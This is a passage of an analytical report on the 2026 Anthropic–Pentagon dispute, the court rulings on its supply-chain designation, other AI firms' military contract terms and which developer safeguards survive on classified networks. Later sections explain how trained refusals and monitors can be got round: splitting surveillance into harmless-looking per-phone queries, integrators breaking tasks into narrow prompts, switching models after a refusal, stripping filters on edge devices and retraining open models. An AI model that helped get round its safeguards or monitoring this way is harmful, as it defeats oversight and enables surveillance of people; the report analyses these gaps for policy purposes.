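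The DoD also has a practical argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the DoD, is right that a commander needs to know what a system will do. But disclosing a limit reduces that uncertainty, whereas a commander might discover a hidden limit only when the system refuses. A rule that treats open and hidden limits alike doesn't reward suppliers for disclosing theirs.

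The rule is also very broad. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover every one of them. Section 4713 protects the others by also requiring a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. This requirement protects them only if courts examine the finding closely, and the majority accepted Hegseth's. The Lawfare article, which deals with § 3252, argues that the government needs no extraordinary power to drop a vendor because ordinary procurement law already allows it.

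The DoD answered that cancelling its own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors sell to it. This is a serious point, because much of the military's access to Claude came through Palantir. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum never mentioned the problem and that ordinary rules also appear to offer ways to deal with subcontractors.

The courts examined different sets of actions when they considered motive. Lin also had to judge a government-wide ban and a boycott covering every defence contractor, and concern about military software does little to explain either. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion that matched the DoD's stated concern much better. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day in the same dispute, and it is hard to believe he had a different reason for each.

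### Claude's removal from the military

The DoD kept using Claude after calling Anthropic a security risk. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that this was contradictory, since the department required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it. The DoD could reply that removing a model from systems in daily use takes time, and that removing it suddenly would create other risks.

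The war in Iran took place during the phase-out. According to Fox News, the US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says humans made the final decisions. As far as the California court's findings show, the two limits remained in the DoD's usage policy throughout, but neither prohibited Claude from proposing targets, as it reportedly did.

It is unclear when the phase-out ended. The order of 5 March implied a deadline of 1 September. On 27 August Lin still referred to a version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use" at the DoD. Michael said the Maven and Palantir work had moved months before September, while Vincent reported an October date for all classified work. Both could be true if other classified systems took longer. But Michael is a party to the dispute, and his account is the main public evidence about Maven.

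Accounts of the contracts conflict too. The Clearinghouse writes that the DoD cancelled them after the designation. But the government's lawyers argued in the California case that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and Lin attributed that to her March injunction.

Meanwhile, other officials wanted Anthropic's newer technology. In April the company announced a project to use Mythos, its latest model, for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying the model. The NSA is part of the DoD, so part of the department was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model weeks after Hegseth had ordered the company's products removed. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate with a company it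 considered an intolerable risk.

Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other DoD-related clients. It put the total loss for 2026 at several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to another company's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew between April and June. Lin gave these reports little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then.

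After the September ruling, Michael wrote that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments. Anthropic told Reuters that it respectfully disagreed (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors that rely on Claude for federal work face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic eventually wins. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision made contractors' position less certain.

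On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will agree, noting that it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample for a forecast, and Anthropic's case was still open in November.

### What Anthropic's bargaining position was worth

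Anthropic negotiated from about as strong a position as an AI supplier has had, because the DoD had no ready replacement for Claude on its classified networks. That position kept the DoD negotiating over the two limits for three months and exchanging drafts after the designations. Lin did not describe the terms of the last draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether Michael was close to accepting the limits or expected Anthropic to give way.

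But the position was temporary, because Anthropic could delay the DoD's change of suppliers and make it more expensive, but could not prevent it. The department depended on Claude, so an immediate break would have been costly, but six months of continued supply removed much of that cost. OpenAI's classified agreement, reached the day Hegseth acted, gave the department an alternative.

The courts could not have kept the limits in place either. Even Lin's ruling for Anthropic left the DoD free to switch to another supplier. If the full D.C. Circuit also rules for the company, contractors could use Claude in defence work again, but the DoD would still have no duty to buy it or to accept the two limits. The law can protect a supplier from punishment for refusing, but that protection gives it no say in how the military uses another company's model.

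Before 2026, a company that refused the DoD's terms could expect to lose a contract. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the next company to refuse might also lose the business of every contractor that wants to use its product in DoD work. A company with few military customers may not care, but one that sells to many defence contractors has a strong reason to accept the terms. The case may also discourage companies from objecting in public. Lin's ruling protects their right to do so, but her first order came a month after the punishment began, and by then customers were already reconsidering their contracts.

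The threat of designation depends on the DoD having another supplier, since otherwise the DoD would be cutting itself off from the technology. Anthropic's refusal is therefore probably better evidence of what one company can achieve alone than of what several could achieve by insisting on the same terms. Its competitors also had a chance to bargain in 2026, and they signed agreements with the DoD.

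## What do the contracts other companies signed commit the parties to?

As far as outsiders can tell, the DoD promised the other companies little beyond obeying the law. The main exception is a clause on purchased personal data that OpenAI added in March 2026, and that clause could be read narrowly. Google's reported terms include an expectation about surveillance and weapons but don't clearly prohibit either. xAI's terms are secret.

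No classified agreement is public in full. OpenAI has published extracts from its own, and one unnamed person described Google's to a reporter. The best documentary evidence is in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). It draws on more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The records cover the July 2025 awards and later amendments. Only OpenAI's records cover classified networks, and as of September the government had not yet released the equivalent records for the other companies.

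### What the companies agreed to do

Besides providing access to software, all four companies agreed in the July 2025 awards to brief the DoD on how their models perform, comment on its plans for adopting AI, forecast the risks of future models and join tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. In return, the DoD could give them test data and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces.

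Some of this could make military AI safer, because a buyer that knows how a model tends to fail can plan around it. But the warnings come from the seller, and Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She said the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence, and she would rely on independent assessments instead.

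OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February adds a commitment to place its engineers with military users, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. It also has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The Google and xAI documents contain no such section, but their classified agreements remain unreleased, so this is weak evidence of a real difference.

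### OpenAI's terms on weapons and high-stakes decisions

The contract extract OpenAI published in February lets the DoD use the system "for all lawful purposes". It adds that any use must fit the law, operational needs and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The law already binds the DoD, and the department decides what its operations need. The protocols could matter more, but the extract does not identify whose they are. If they include OpenAI's, the contract gives the company's safety stack some backing. If they are only the DoD's, the phrase gives OpenAI nothing to enforce beyond the department's own practice.

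The next sentence bars the DoD from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It therefore prohibits only what other rules already prohibit, and few rules require human control. US Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the DoD from using lethal autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 also doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

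If the DoD approved a drone that searches a defined area for two hours and attacks any enemy radar it finds, the clause would not stop an OpenAI model from directing the drone unless a law or policy required a person to control each strike. The contract would still require rigorous testing in realistic conditions, as the directive does. The main barrier to this use is a separate term in the agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the cloud and off devices in the field.

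The DoD could also change the clause more easily than it could change a free-standing prohibition, because the department writes its own policy. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reported this concern within days of the announcement.

The contract treats OpenAI's third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions, similarly. The company's example is a "social credit" system, which scores citizens on their behaviour. The contract only forbids the AI system from taking over high-stakes decisions that the same authorities require a human to approve. If no rule requires a person to approve the scores, the published wording doesn't prohibit the scoring.

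An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines. The published clauses are narrower than the red lines as OpenAI states them. Unpublished terms may cover the rest, or OpenAI may be counting its technical controls as part of the protection.

### OpenAI's terms on surveillance

The February extract requires the DoD to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the main surveillance statutes and its own directives when it handles private information for intelligence purposes. It also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The words "unconstrained" and "private" narrow this prohibition, because the DoD can describe monitoring under any internal procedure as constrained, and information sold by data brokers may not count as private. The extract also rules out domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus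 Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit it.

Anthropic had worried about the gap covering purchased data. According to Axios, the company asked for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, and the DoD refused. OpenAI's spokesperson replied to critics that the military may use public information only for authorised national security missions. That limits collection, but a broad enough mission would still allow a great deal of it.

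OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, went further and wrote on X that the DoD had "no legal authority" to obtain or analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) calls this false, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report on purchases of such data and the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose lawyers had approved buying Americans' location data without a warrant. If OpenAI shared Mulligan's understanding of the law when it negotiated the February text, it may have thought the general references to statutes already covered purchased data.

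The amendment of 2 March addresses the gap by stating that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It also records the DoD's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through personal information bought from companies.

How much this forbids depends partly on the opening phrase, which Tillipman says can be read in two ways. It could reinforce the ban, in which case the DoD cannot deliberately track Americans through purchased data even though the law allows it. Or it could limit the ban to what the law already forbids, in which case the tracking remains permitted. She favours the second reading because the agreement as a whole defines its limits by reference to legal authorities that the government interprets.

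The second sentence gives OpenAI a good reply. The parties had little reason to mention purchased data specifically if the ban covered only surveillance that was already illegal. Courts generally prefer a reading that gives every part of a contract some effect, so the broader reading might well win in court. But until a dispute reached court, the DoD would be acting on its own reading.

The word "intentionally" creates a different problem. Suppose an analyst has the model trace a foreign smuggling ring through purchased phone locations, and the results include the movements of 300 Americans who were near the suspects. Because the analyst did not set out to track them, intelligence agencies would call this incidental collection, which they have long treated as lawful. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include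 such foreseeable results or requires special handling for them. The published text includes neither protection.

The published text does not define "surveillance" either. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the DoD would consider it surveillance to use a model to build dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. He is not a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but anyone can check that the published text lacks a definition.

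OpenAI also reported that the DoD had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service. The contract language OpenAI quoted does not include this affirmation. The company wrote in its post that serving those agencies would require a new agreement, while Altman wrote that it would require "a follow-on modification" to the existing one. Rozenshtein told The Intercept that a real restriction of this kind would be in the contract, not in a tweet. Carson did not believe the provision existed, because it would keep the tools out of intelligence work during the war in Iran.

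Even so, the DoD accepted wording on purchased data from OpenAI within days of refusing Anthropic's. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a DoD official said this showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". It could equally mean that the DoD thought OpenAI's wording would restrict it little. In July, Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered other companies narrower terms than he offered Anthropic. An answer would help show which explanation is right.

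### Does the contract freeze present law?

OpenAI says its contract requires the DoD to keep to current standards on surveillance and weapons even if the laws or policies change, because the contract refers to those laws and policies "as they exist today".

The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control refers to law, regulation and policy without a date. The surveillance statutes are cited with their years of enactment, such as 1978 for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but those years are part of their usual names. Congress has amended that act many times, so "1978" can hardly mean the original text.

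The freeze may come from an unpublished clause. Tillipman writes that without the full agreement, the public cannot assess how the freeze works or who would enforce it. She also points out that the parties' agreement about what the Fourth Amendment requires lasts only until the government changes its interpretation. The DoD can therefore remain free to reinterpret a rule even when a contract fixes its text.

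A freeze would also preserve the gaps in current law. It could stop the DoD from relying on a looser weapons directive, but it would not create a ban on autonomous weapons where none exists now.

### A disputed clause on refusals

The released records include an earlier change to OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, which calls for a version of the technology with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this document a draft and said it had rejected the language and the DoD had agreed to remove it. The DoD also denies that the final contract contains the language.

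Several facts give reason to doubt this account. The records request covered only final documents, and none of the released papers is labeled a draft. A separate document that both parties signed on 6 February indicates that they agreed to an expanded P00003. The government's lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the executed contract, but withdrew that confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. A filing mistake could explain all of this. A copy of the executed text would settle the question.

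The parties do not dispute that the DoD asked for the clause. If it had been kept, it would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safety stack, because a company that has promised its customer as few refusals as possible cannot freely decide what its model refuses.

### Google's reported terms

Almost everything public about Google's terms comes from The Information, a technology news site, which cited one person familiar with the agreement. Reuters could not verify the account, according to its April 2026 report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a different source who confirmed the "all lawful use" term, so that term is better supported. Google acknowledged the deal and called it an extension of a November agreement, according to The Decoder. In a statement quoted in Engadget's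 *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, Google defended giving the government access to its commercial models under "industry-standard practices and terms".

The Information reports that Google and the DoD agreed that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the US or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". OpenAI's amendment uses "shall not", which normally creates a duty in a contract. "Should not" normally expresses an expectation, and "not intended for" describes the product. If the DoD used Gemini for domestic mass surveillance, Google would struggle to show that the DoD had broken a promise.

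The sentence is also ambiguous, because the condition about human oversight might apply only to autonomous weapons or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the parties don't object to mass surveillance that a person supervises. Google's public statement of its position has the same ambiguity. The sentence is broader than OpenAI's wording in one respect, because it expressly includes "target selection". That could cover a model that only proposes targets, although the DoD would probably argue that an officer's review counts as appropriate oversight.

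Under another reported term, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google could still object to an unlawful operation, but in practice the government would already have decided that the operation was lawful.

The agreement also reportedly requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, told Nolan that if a safeguard stops the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove it. That is a natural reading, but "help in adjusting" may let Google influence which settings change and how far. The press accounts do not mention a right to decline.

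Bullock and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, consider Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's. The comparison is uneven because OpenAI chose which clauses to publish, while Google had no say in what The Information's source revealed. Bullock also cautions that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract may undermine the published ones.

### xAI and the companies cleared by May

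*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (Axios, 2026) reports that a defence official confirmed xAI's classified agreement in February and that the company accepted the "all lawful use" standard. The contract has not been published, and xAI did not respond to questions. The company may have accepted no further limits, or accepted some and kept them confidential.

On 1 May the DoD announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and gives no other terms. A DoD spokesperson said some of the companies were already under contract while others were still settling details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to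 deploy their AI* (2026). OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had announced in early March.

The eight agreements cover different things. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide computing infrastructure on which other companies' models can run. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* explains that Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, which are open, so users can inspect and modify them. A DoD team with its own copy of a model could probably retrain it without asking Nvidia, so a clause on who may adjust the guardrails would matter less than it would for a closed model. Reflection had not yet released a model, and its spokeswoman called the deal a "shared understanding".

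One of the companies reportedly obtained language requiring human oversight of missions where AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) attributes this to an unnamed person and does not identify the company. This suggests that the DoD was still willing to put some limits in writing after its dispute with Anthropic, though the second limit adds little to what the Constitution already requires.

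In her July letter, Warren complained that the DoD had given no details of the contracts beyond the standard of lawful use. She asked for the full text of all eight contracts and an explanation of any differences between them.

### Israel's Project Nimbus contract

Project Nimbus, Israel's cloud-computing contract with Google and Amazon, bars the companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service, according to a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian. The investigation, which The Wire republished, drew on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract.

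According to the Guardian's account in Dawn, Israeli officials feared that if the companies' technology were linked to human rights violations, campaigners would pressure the companies or European courts would order them to limit their business with Israel. The ban therefore also covers restrictions that follow from a change in company policy. If Google later adopted a stricter rule on military use, it could not cut off Israel's access for breaking that rule.

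The Nimbus contract reportedly bars suppliers from suspending service or withdrawing in response to misuse, a tighter restriction than any in the known American terms. Google's reported agreement with the DoD denies Google a veto over lawful operations, but nothing public suggests that the company has given up the right to leave. Microsoft cut off parts of its contract with Israel's defence ministry on ethical grounds, which a supplier bound by the Nimbus terms could not lawfully do.

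The Nimbus contract shows that a government can exempt itself from a supplier's usage policy without asking the supplier to rewrite it. Google and Amazon could keep publishing the same terms of service but have no right to enforce them against Israel. Nimbus covers cloud services in general, so it does not show how Israel treats refusals trained into an AI model.

### The known terms compared

| Agreement | Permitted uses | Who interprets the terms first | Who may change guardrails | Supplier's remedy | Quality of evidence |
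|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and DoD | All lawful purposes, with conditions on weapons and surveillance | DoD | OpenAI, by its own account | Termination, by its own account | Published extracts and redacted records |
| Google and DoD | Any lawful government purpose | DoD, with no Google veto | Google must help at the government's request | Unknown | One unnamed source, with separate confirmation of the permitted uses |
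| xAI and DoD | All lawful use | Probably DoD | Unknown | Unknown | A defence official and press reports, no text |
| Nvidia and DoD | Lawful operational use | Probably DoD | Probably anyone running a copy of the open model | Unknown | DoD announcement and press reports |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Reflection and DoD | Lawful operational use | Probably DoD | Unknown | Unknown | DoD announcement, no text |
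| Google, Amazon and Israel | Companies may not restrict use, even for breach of their terms | Unknown | Unknown | No suspension or withdrawal over a breach of their terms | Press reports of leaked documents |

### What a supplier can do about a breach

Suppose OpenAI concludes in June that a command has been tracking Americans through purchased data since April. The DoD answers that the tracking was incidental to a foreign intelligence task. The two now disagree about whether the DoD tracked Americans "intentionally", and the tracking continues unless the DoD stops it or a technical control blocks it.

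Under a standard federal contract, the Contract Disputes Act would govern a dispute between the supplier and the government. Tillipman explains that the supplier normally has to keep doing the work while it pursues its claim, that a decision may take months or years, and that the usual remedy is money. The government can also order changes to the work or end the contract for its own convenience.

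That act does not apply to other transaction agreements. The parties may copy its procedures, choose different ones or include none. In March, Tillipman noted that OpenAI had not revealed which type of contract it had signed. Records obtained by The Intercept suggest it was an other transaction agreement, because they include the February terms as an amendment to the July 2025 award, which was one. OpenAI therefore probably has only the remedies it negotiated, and the only one it has disclosed is that it could terminate the contract. Google's deal extends an agreement from November, and its type is less clear.

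Money would be a poor remedy for misuse in any case, because OpenAI would find it hard to prove what it lost when its customer tracked strangers. The people being tracked are not parties to the contract and ordinarily could not sue under it. They keep their constitutional and statutory rights, but those may not cover data the government lawfully bought. So where the March amendment goes furthest beyond existing law, OpenAI may be the only party able to enforce it.

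Termination also comes too late, since the supplier can act only after the misuse has happened and been discovered. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Termination withdraws the model from all its uses, including maintenance schedules and translation, and a supplier would hesitate to do that over one disputed search, particularly after seeing how the DoD treated Anthropic. The government might also refuse to give up the model, as the reported plan to keep Claude by force suggests.

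When asked, Altman said he worried about a later dispute with the DoD over what was legal, and that it "clearly exposes us to some risk". He also told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". A technical control could stop a prohibited request before any harm occurs, which no contractual remedy can do. But the published extract does not specify whether OpenAI's controls or the DoD's right to every lawful use would prevail if the two conflicted.

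## Which safeguards still work once a model runs on a military network?

Trained refusals remain after delivery because they are part of the model. A supplier's other technical safeguards depend on whether the supplier can still access the system once the military is using it. Anthropic could not access Claude Gov at all. OpenAI says it can access its models on the DoD's classified networks, but no outsider has publicly confirmed this.

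### What remained on Claude Gov

The August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contains the best public account of a supplier's safeguards on a national security system. The commercial version of Claude has three safeguards: training, a monitoring system that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov had the training, a much weaker monitoring system and a looser usage policy.

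A copy of Claude deployed on a military network doesn't learn or change while people use it, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the DoD test before the department approves it. The refusals trained into the model therefore keep working without Anthropic's help, but any flaws also remain. If someone discovers a prompt that gets Claude to ignore its training, Anthropic could quickly add a filter for commercial customers, but Claude Gov might stay vulnerable until a new model had passed its tests.

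Trained refusals also work best when a request looks wrong on its own. Claude might refuse to profile everyone who attended a protest. But if an analyst asks where one phone went that day, then asks the same about the next phone, each request looks like ordinary intelligence work. Somebody has to compare the requests to notice what the analyst is doing.

Claude Gov's monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts. The court did not identify who, if anyone, read the scores. If DoD staff reviewed them, they might have caught users who broke the department's own rules.

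The court called the usage policy for DoD work "a purely contractual limit". If a command had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans in 2025, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it.

Most of these facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an interest in his account, because its lack of control was its best answer to the charge that it might sabotage the model. But the government had strong reason to contradict him and offered no evidence against his account of Anthropic's access. It also relied on his description of the DoD's testing. His account is therefore much stronger evidence than a company blog post, but it is not an independent technical inspection.

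### How OpenAI's safety stack is supposed to work

In OpenAI's stated design, the model stays in a cloud data centre and military users send requests to it. OpenAI runs classifiers alongside the model and can update them. Its security-cleared engineers help the users, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". The company says this arrangement lets it independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says it will not supply the DoD with models that lack safety training or have their guardrails turned off.

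If the design works as described, it fills several of the gaps in Claude Gov. OpenAI could respond to a newly discovered trick by changing a classifier instead of training a new model, and its researchers could look for patterns across many requests. Tillipman thinks that, on paper, the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection available.

OpenAI does not say whether its classifiers block requests or only flag them, or whether its staff can read the prompts, so it is unclear how much the stack can do. Having staff "in the loop" could mean that they approve sensitive uses or that they answer technical questions when asked.

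The stack was also unfinished when OpenAI announced it. In early March, Altman said the company did not yet fully understand which safeguards a secure deployment needed and would work them out with the DoD step by step, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. Days earlier, OpenAI had claimed its agreement had more guardrails than any previous one for classified use.

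Even a good classifier creates a lot of work for the people who review its flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users make a million requests a day and 100 of them are prohibited. If the classifier catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate requests, it produces about 10,090 flags a day, fewer than one in a hundred of them correct. Twenty cleared reviewers who each check 100 flags a day would get through about a fifth of them. If they chose flags at random, they would find about 18 of the 90 prohibited requests. OpenAI could shorten the queue by making the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more misuse. Automatic blocking would need no reviewers, but it would also stop about 10,000 legitimate requests a day, which the DoD would be unlikely to tolerate.

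A classifier may also lack the facts that make a request prohibited. A request to trace a phone might not show whether the phone's owner is American or whether the analyst has legal authority. An engineer with a security clearance working alongside the analyst could ask, so OpenAI's staff may matter more than its software in surveillance cases.

OpenAI also relies on the cloud-only rule to prevent the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, which it says would require edge deployment. A drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio link does need a model on board, but a drone with a working link could send sensor data to a model in the cloud and receive instructions back. The delay would rule this out for some weapons, but not all. The cloud-only rule makes fully autonomous weapons harder to build with OpenAI's models, but it doesn't stop a model in the cloud from proposing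 targets to an officer.

### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

| Safeguard | Who can change it | Can the supplier see it working? | Can it stop a use in progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov: training | Anthropic, by training a replacement that the DoD must approve | No | Yes, if the model refuses |
| Claude Gov: monitor | Not public | No | No |
| Claude Gov: usage policy | The parties, by agreement | No | No |
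| OpenAI: training | OpenAI | Probably, through its monitoring | Yes, if the model refuses |
| OpenAI: classifiers | OpenAI | Yes | Probably, though OpenAI does not say so outright |
| OpenAI: cleared staff | OpenAI, with the government controlling clearances | Yes, but how much is unclear | Unclear |

The rows on Claude Gov are based on the court's findings, while those on OpenAI are based mainly on the company's own account. Anthropic gave up most of its business with the DoD to keep two limits it had little technical means of enforcing. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and says it has far more control over what happens afterwards. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its arrangement may offer more protection than Anthropic's despite the weaker contract.

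Each company's account also suited its needs, since Anthropic had to convince a court that it could not interfere with Claude, while OpenAI had to convince its critics that it could intervene. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published and the government cited in court. His company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the DoD's business, so his opinion is weak evidence, but OpenAI has published little that would refute it.

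The DoD's behaviour is also hard to explain if OpenAI has all the control it claims. The department said it feared that Anthropic would interfere with Claude during an operation, and Tillipman writes that the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removes this risk. But a company that can update classifiers on a live system could start blocking requests that worked the day before. Either the DoD has accepted that risk from OpenAI, or OpenAI has less control in practice than it suggests.

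Military users have a legitimate reason to dislike such changes. Wei and Shu warn that updating a model or its safety stack can alter which requests it will process and what errors it makes, even when the update is an improvement. They want the military to be able to keep a chosen version and go back to an earlier one. Claude Gov gave the DoD this stability, because the DoD used the same model it had tested. A stack that OpenAI can change at any time is better at stopping new kinds of misuse, but the customer's earlier test results may no longer apply after a change.

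Outsiders have verified very little of OpenAI's account. The published contract extract does not mention the safety stack by name, and the contract's section on system oversight is fully redacted in the released records. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan promised a clearer explanation of the terms but later told someone on X that she was not obligated to share contract language. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who supported the revised agreement, wrote that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or intelligence agencies, according to The Decoder.

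### How suppliers lose sight of their models

The first obstacle is often the integrator, whose software sits between the user and the model and may split the user's task into narrow requests. An officer planning a strike might click on an area of a map, and the software would then prompt the model to rank 40 sites by their distance from a road. Even someone who could read that prompt might not recognise its purpose. The developer depends on the integrator to explain what the request is for, but the integrator's main duty is to its military customer.

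OpenAI's models reached the DoD through Microsoft while OpenAI still prohibited military use. According to TechRadar, the department had a contract in 2023 with Microsoft, which had a licence to sell OpenAI's technology through its Azure cloud under different policies, so OpenAI's ban did not cover that route.

The same problem could affect the safety stack. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters in September that users of Palantir's Maven had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and preferred them to Anthropic's models, Vincent reports. It isn't public whether requests from Maven pass through OpenAI's own classifiers or only through controls that Palantir runs.

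A supplier that can't see for itself what is happening can ask its integrator, but asking has become risky. Michael cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a software vendor as one reason to call Anthropic a security risk, so a supplier now has to consider how the DoD might interpret its questions.

Suppliers see even less of how their models are used on classified networks. These networks are separate from the public internet, so the usage data that a company normally collects does not automatically reach it. People need a clearance and a work-related reason to see what users are doing. A company's cleared staff may be able to see some of this use, but they cannot describe classified uses to most of their colleagues, who may include the people who wrote the company's safety rules. Google employees warned in their letter to Sundar Pichai that harmful use could occur without their knowledge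 because the work is classified, according to the Miami Herald.

Edge deployment can remove the remaining safeguards. A model on a drone or a field computer may run for weeks without an outside connection, so the supplier cannot monitor it, update a classifier or withdraw the copy. Whoever controls the device may also be able to remove any filters installed on it. The model's trained refusals remain, unless the military has an open model that it can retrain, such as Nvidia's. Reflection, another of the companies the DoD approved for its classified networks in May, also makes open-source AI, according to DW.

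### ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil

Very little is public about guardrails even on the DoD's unclassified platform. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, February 2026) reported that OpenAI would offer the military the same ChatGPT that other users have, with its standard guardrails, so it might refuse some prompts. OpenAI described it as a custom version with safeguards in the model and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses". Both descriptions could be true if the customisation mainly concerned hosting and data protection. But OpenAI's ordinary rules prohibit some lawful uses, such as developing weapons, so if the standard guardrails enforce those rules, the product does not support all lawful uses.

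The product launched on 31 August as ChatGPT Mil. It ran GPT-5.4 Terra, with GPT-5.6 Terra due soon, according to a person familiar with OpenAI's work quoted in DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Joe Larson, who leads OpenAI's government business, said the service came with "clear safeguards" and meaningful human judgement, but the launch reports do not specify which requests it refuses. The February description may also be out of date, because a new model version can refuse different requests.

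Even less is known about Grok for Government. The DoD advertised the product's reasoning modes, workspaces and reusable "playbooks". Neither xAI nor SpaceX answered DefenseScoop's request for comment. Albergotti reported that xAI and Google had removed some restrictions from their models after accepting the "all lawful use" clause, but did not say which ones.

All three suppliers' models on the platform are cleared for Impact Level 5, a DoD standard for cloud systems that handle sensitive unclassified information. A former official cited in Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) said that models go through security testing involving the Defense Information Systems Agency and the NSA before they join. This clearance is good evidence that the platform protects the DoD's data, but it isn't much evidence of whether a model would help a user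 do something wrong.

Isolating military data is sensible, but it may weaken the supplier's monitoring. OpenAI says everything users enter on GenAI.mil stays isolated in the government environment. Companies usually detect misuse by examining what users ask, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether its staff can do this inside that environment.

Users can also choose a different model for each task. If ChatGPT refuses a request, the user can try Grok or Gemini, so a refusal prevents the use only if the other models refuse too. Michael wants several models on the classified networks as well, so that the DoD never again depends on one supplier. That is a good way to avoid relying on a model that has fallen behind, but it also makes each company's guardrails easier to bypass.

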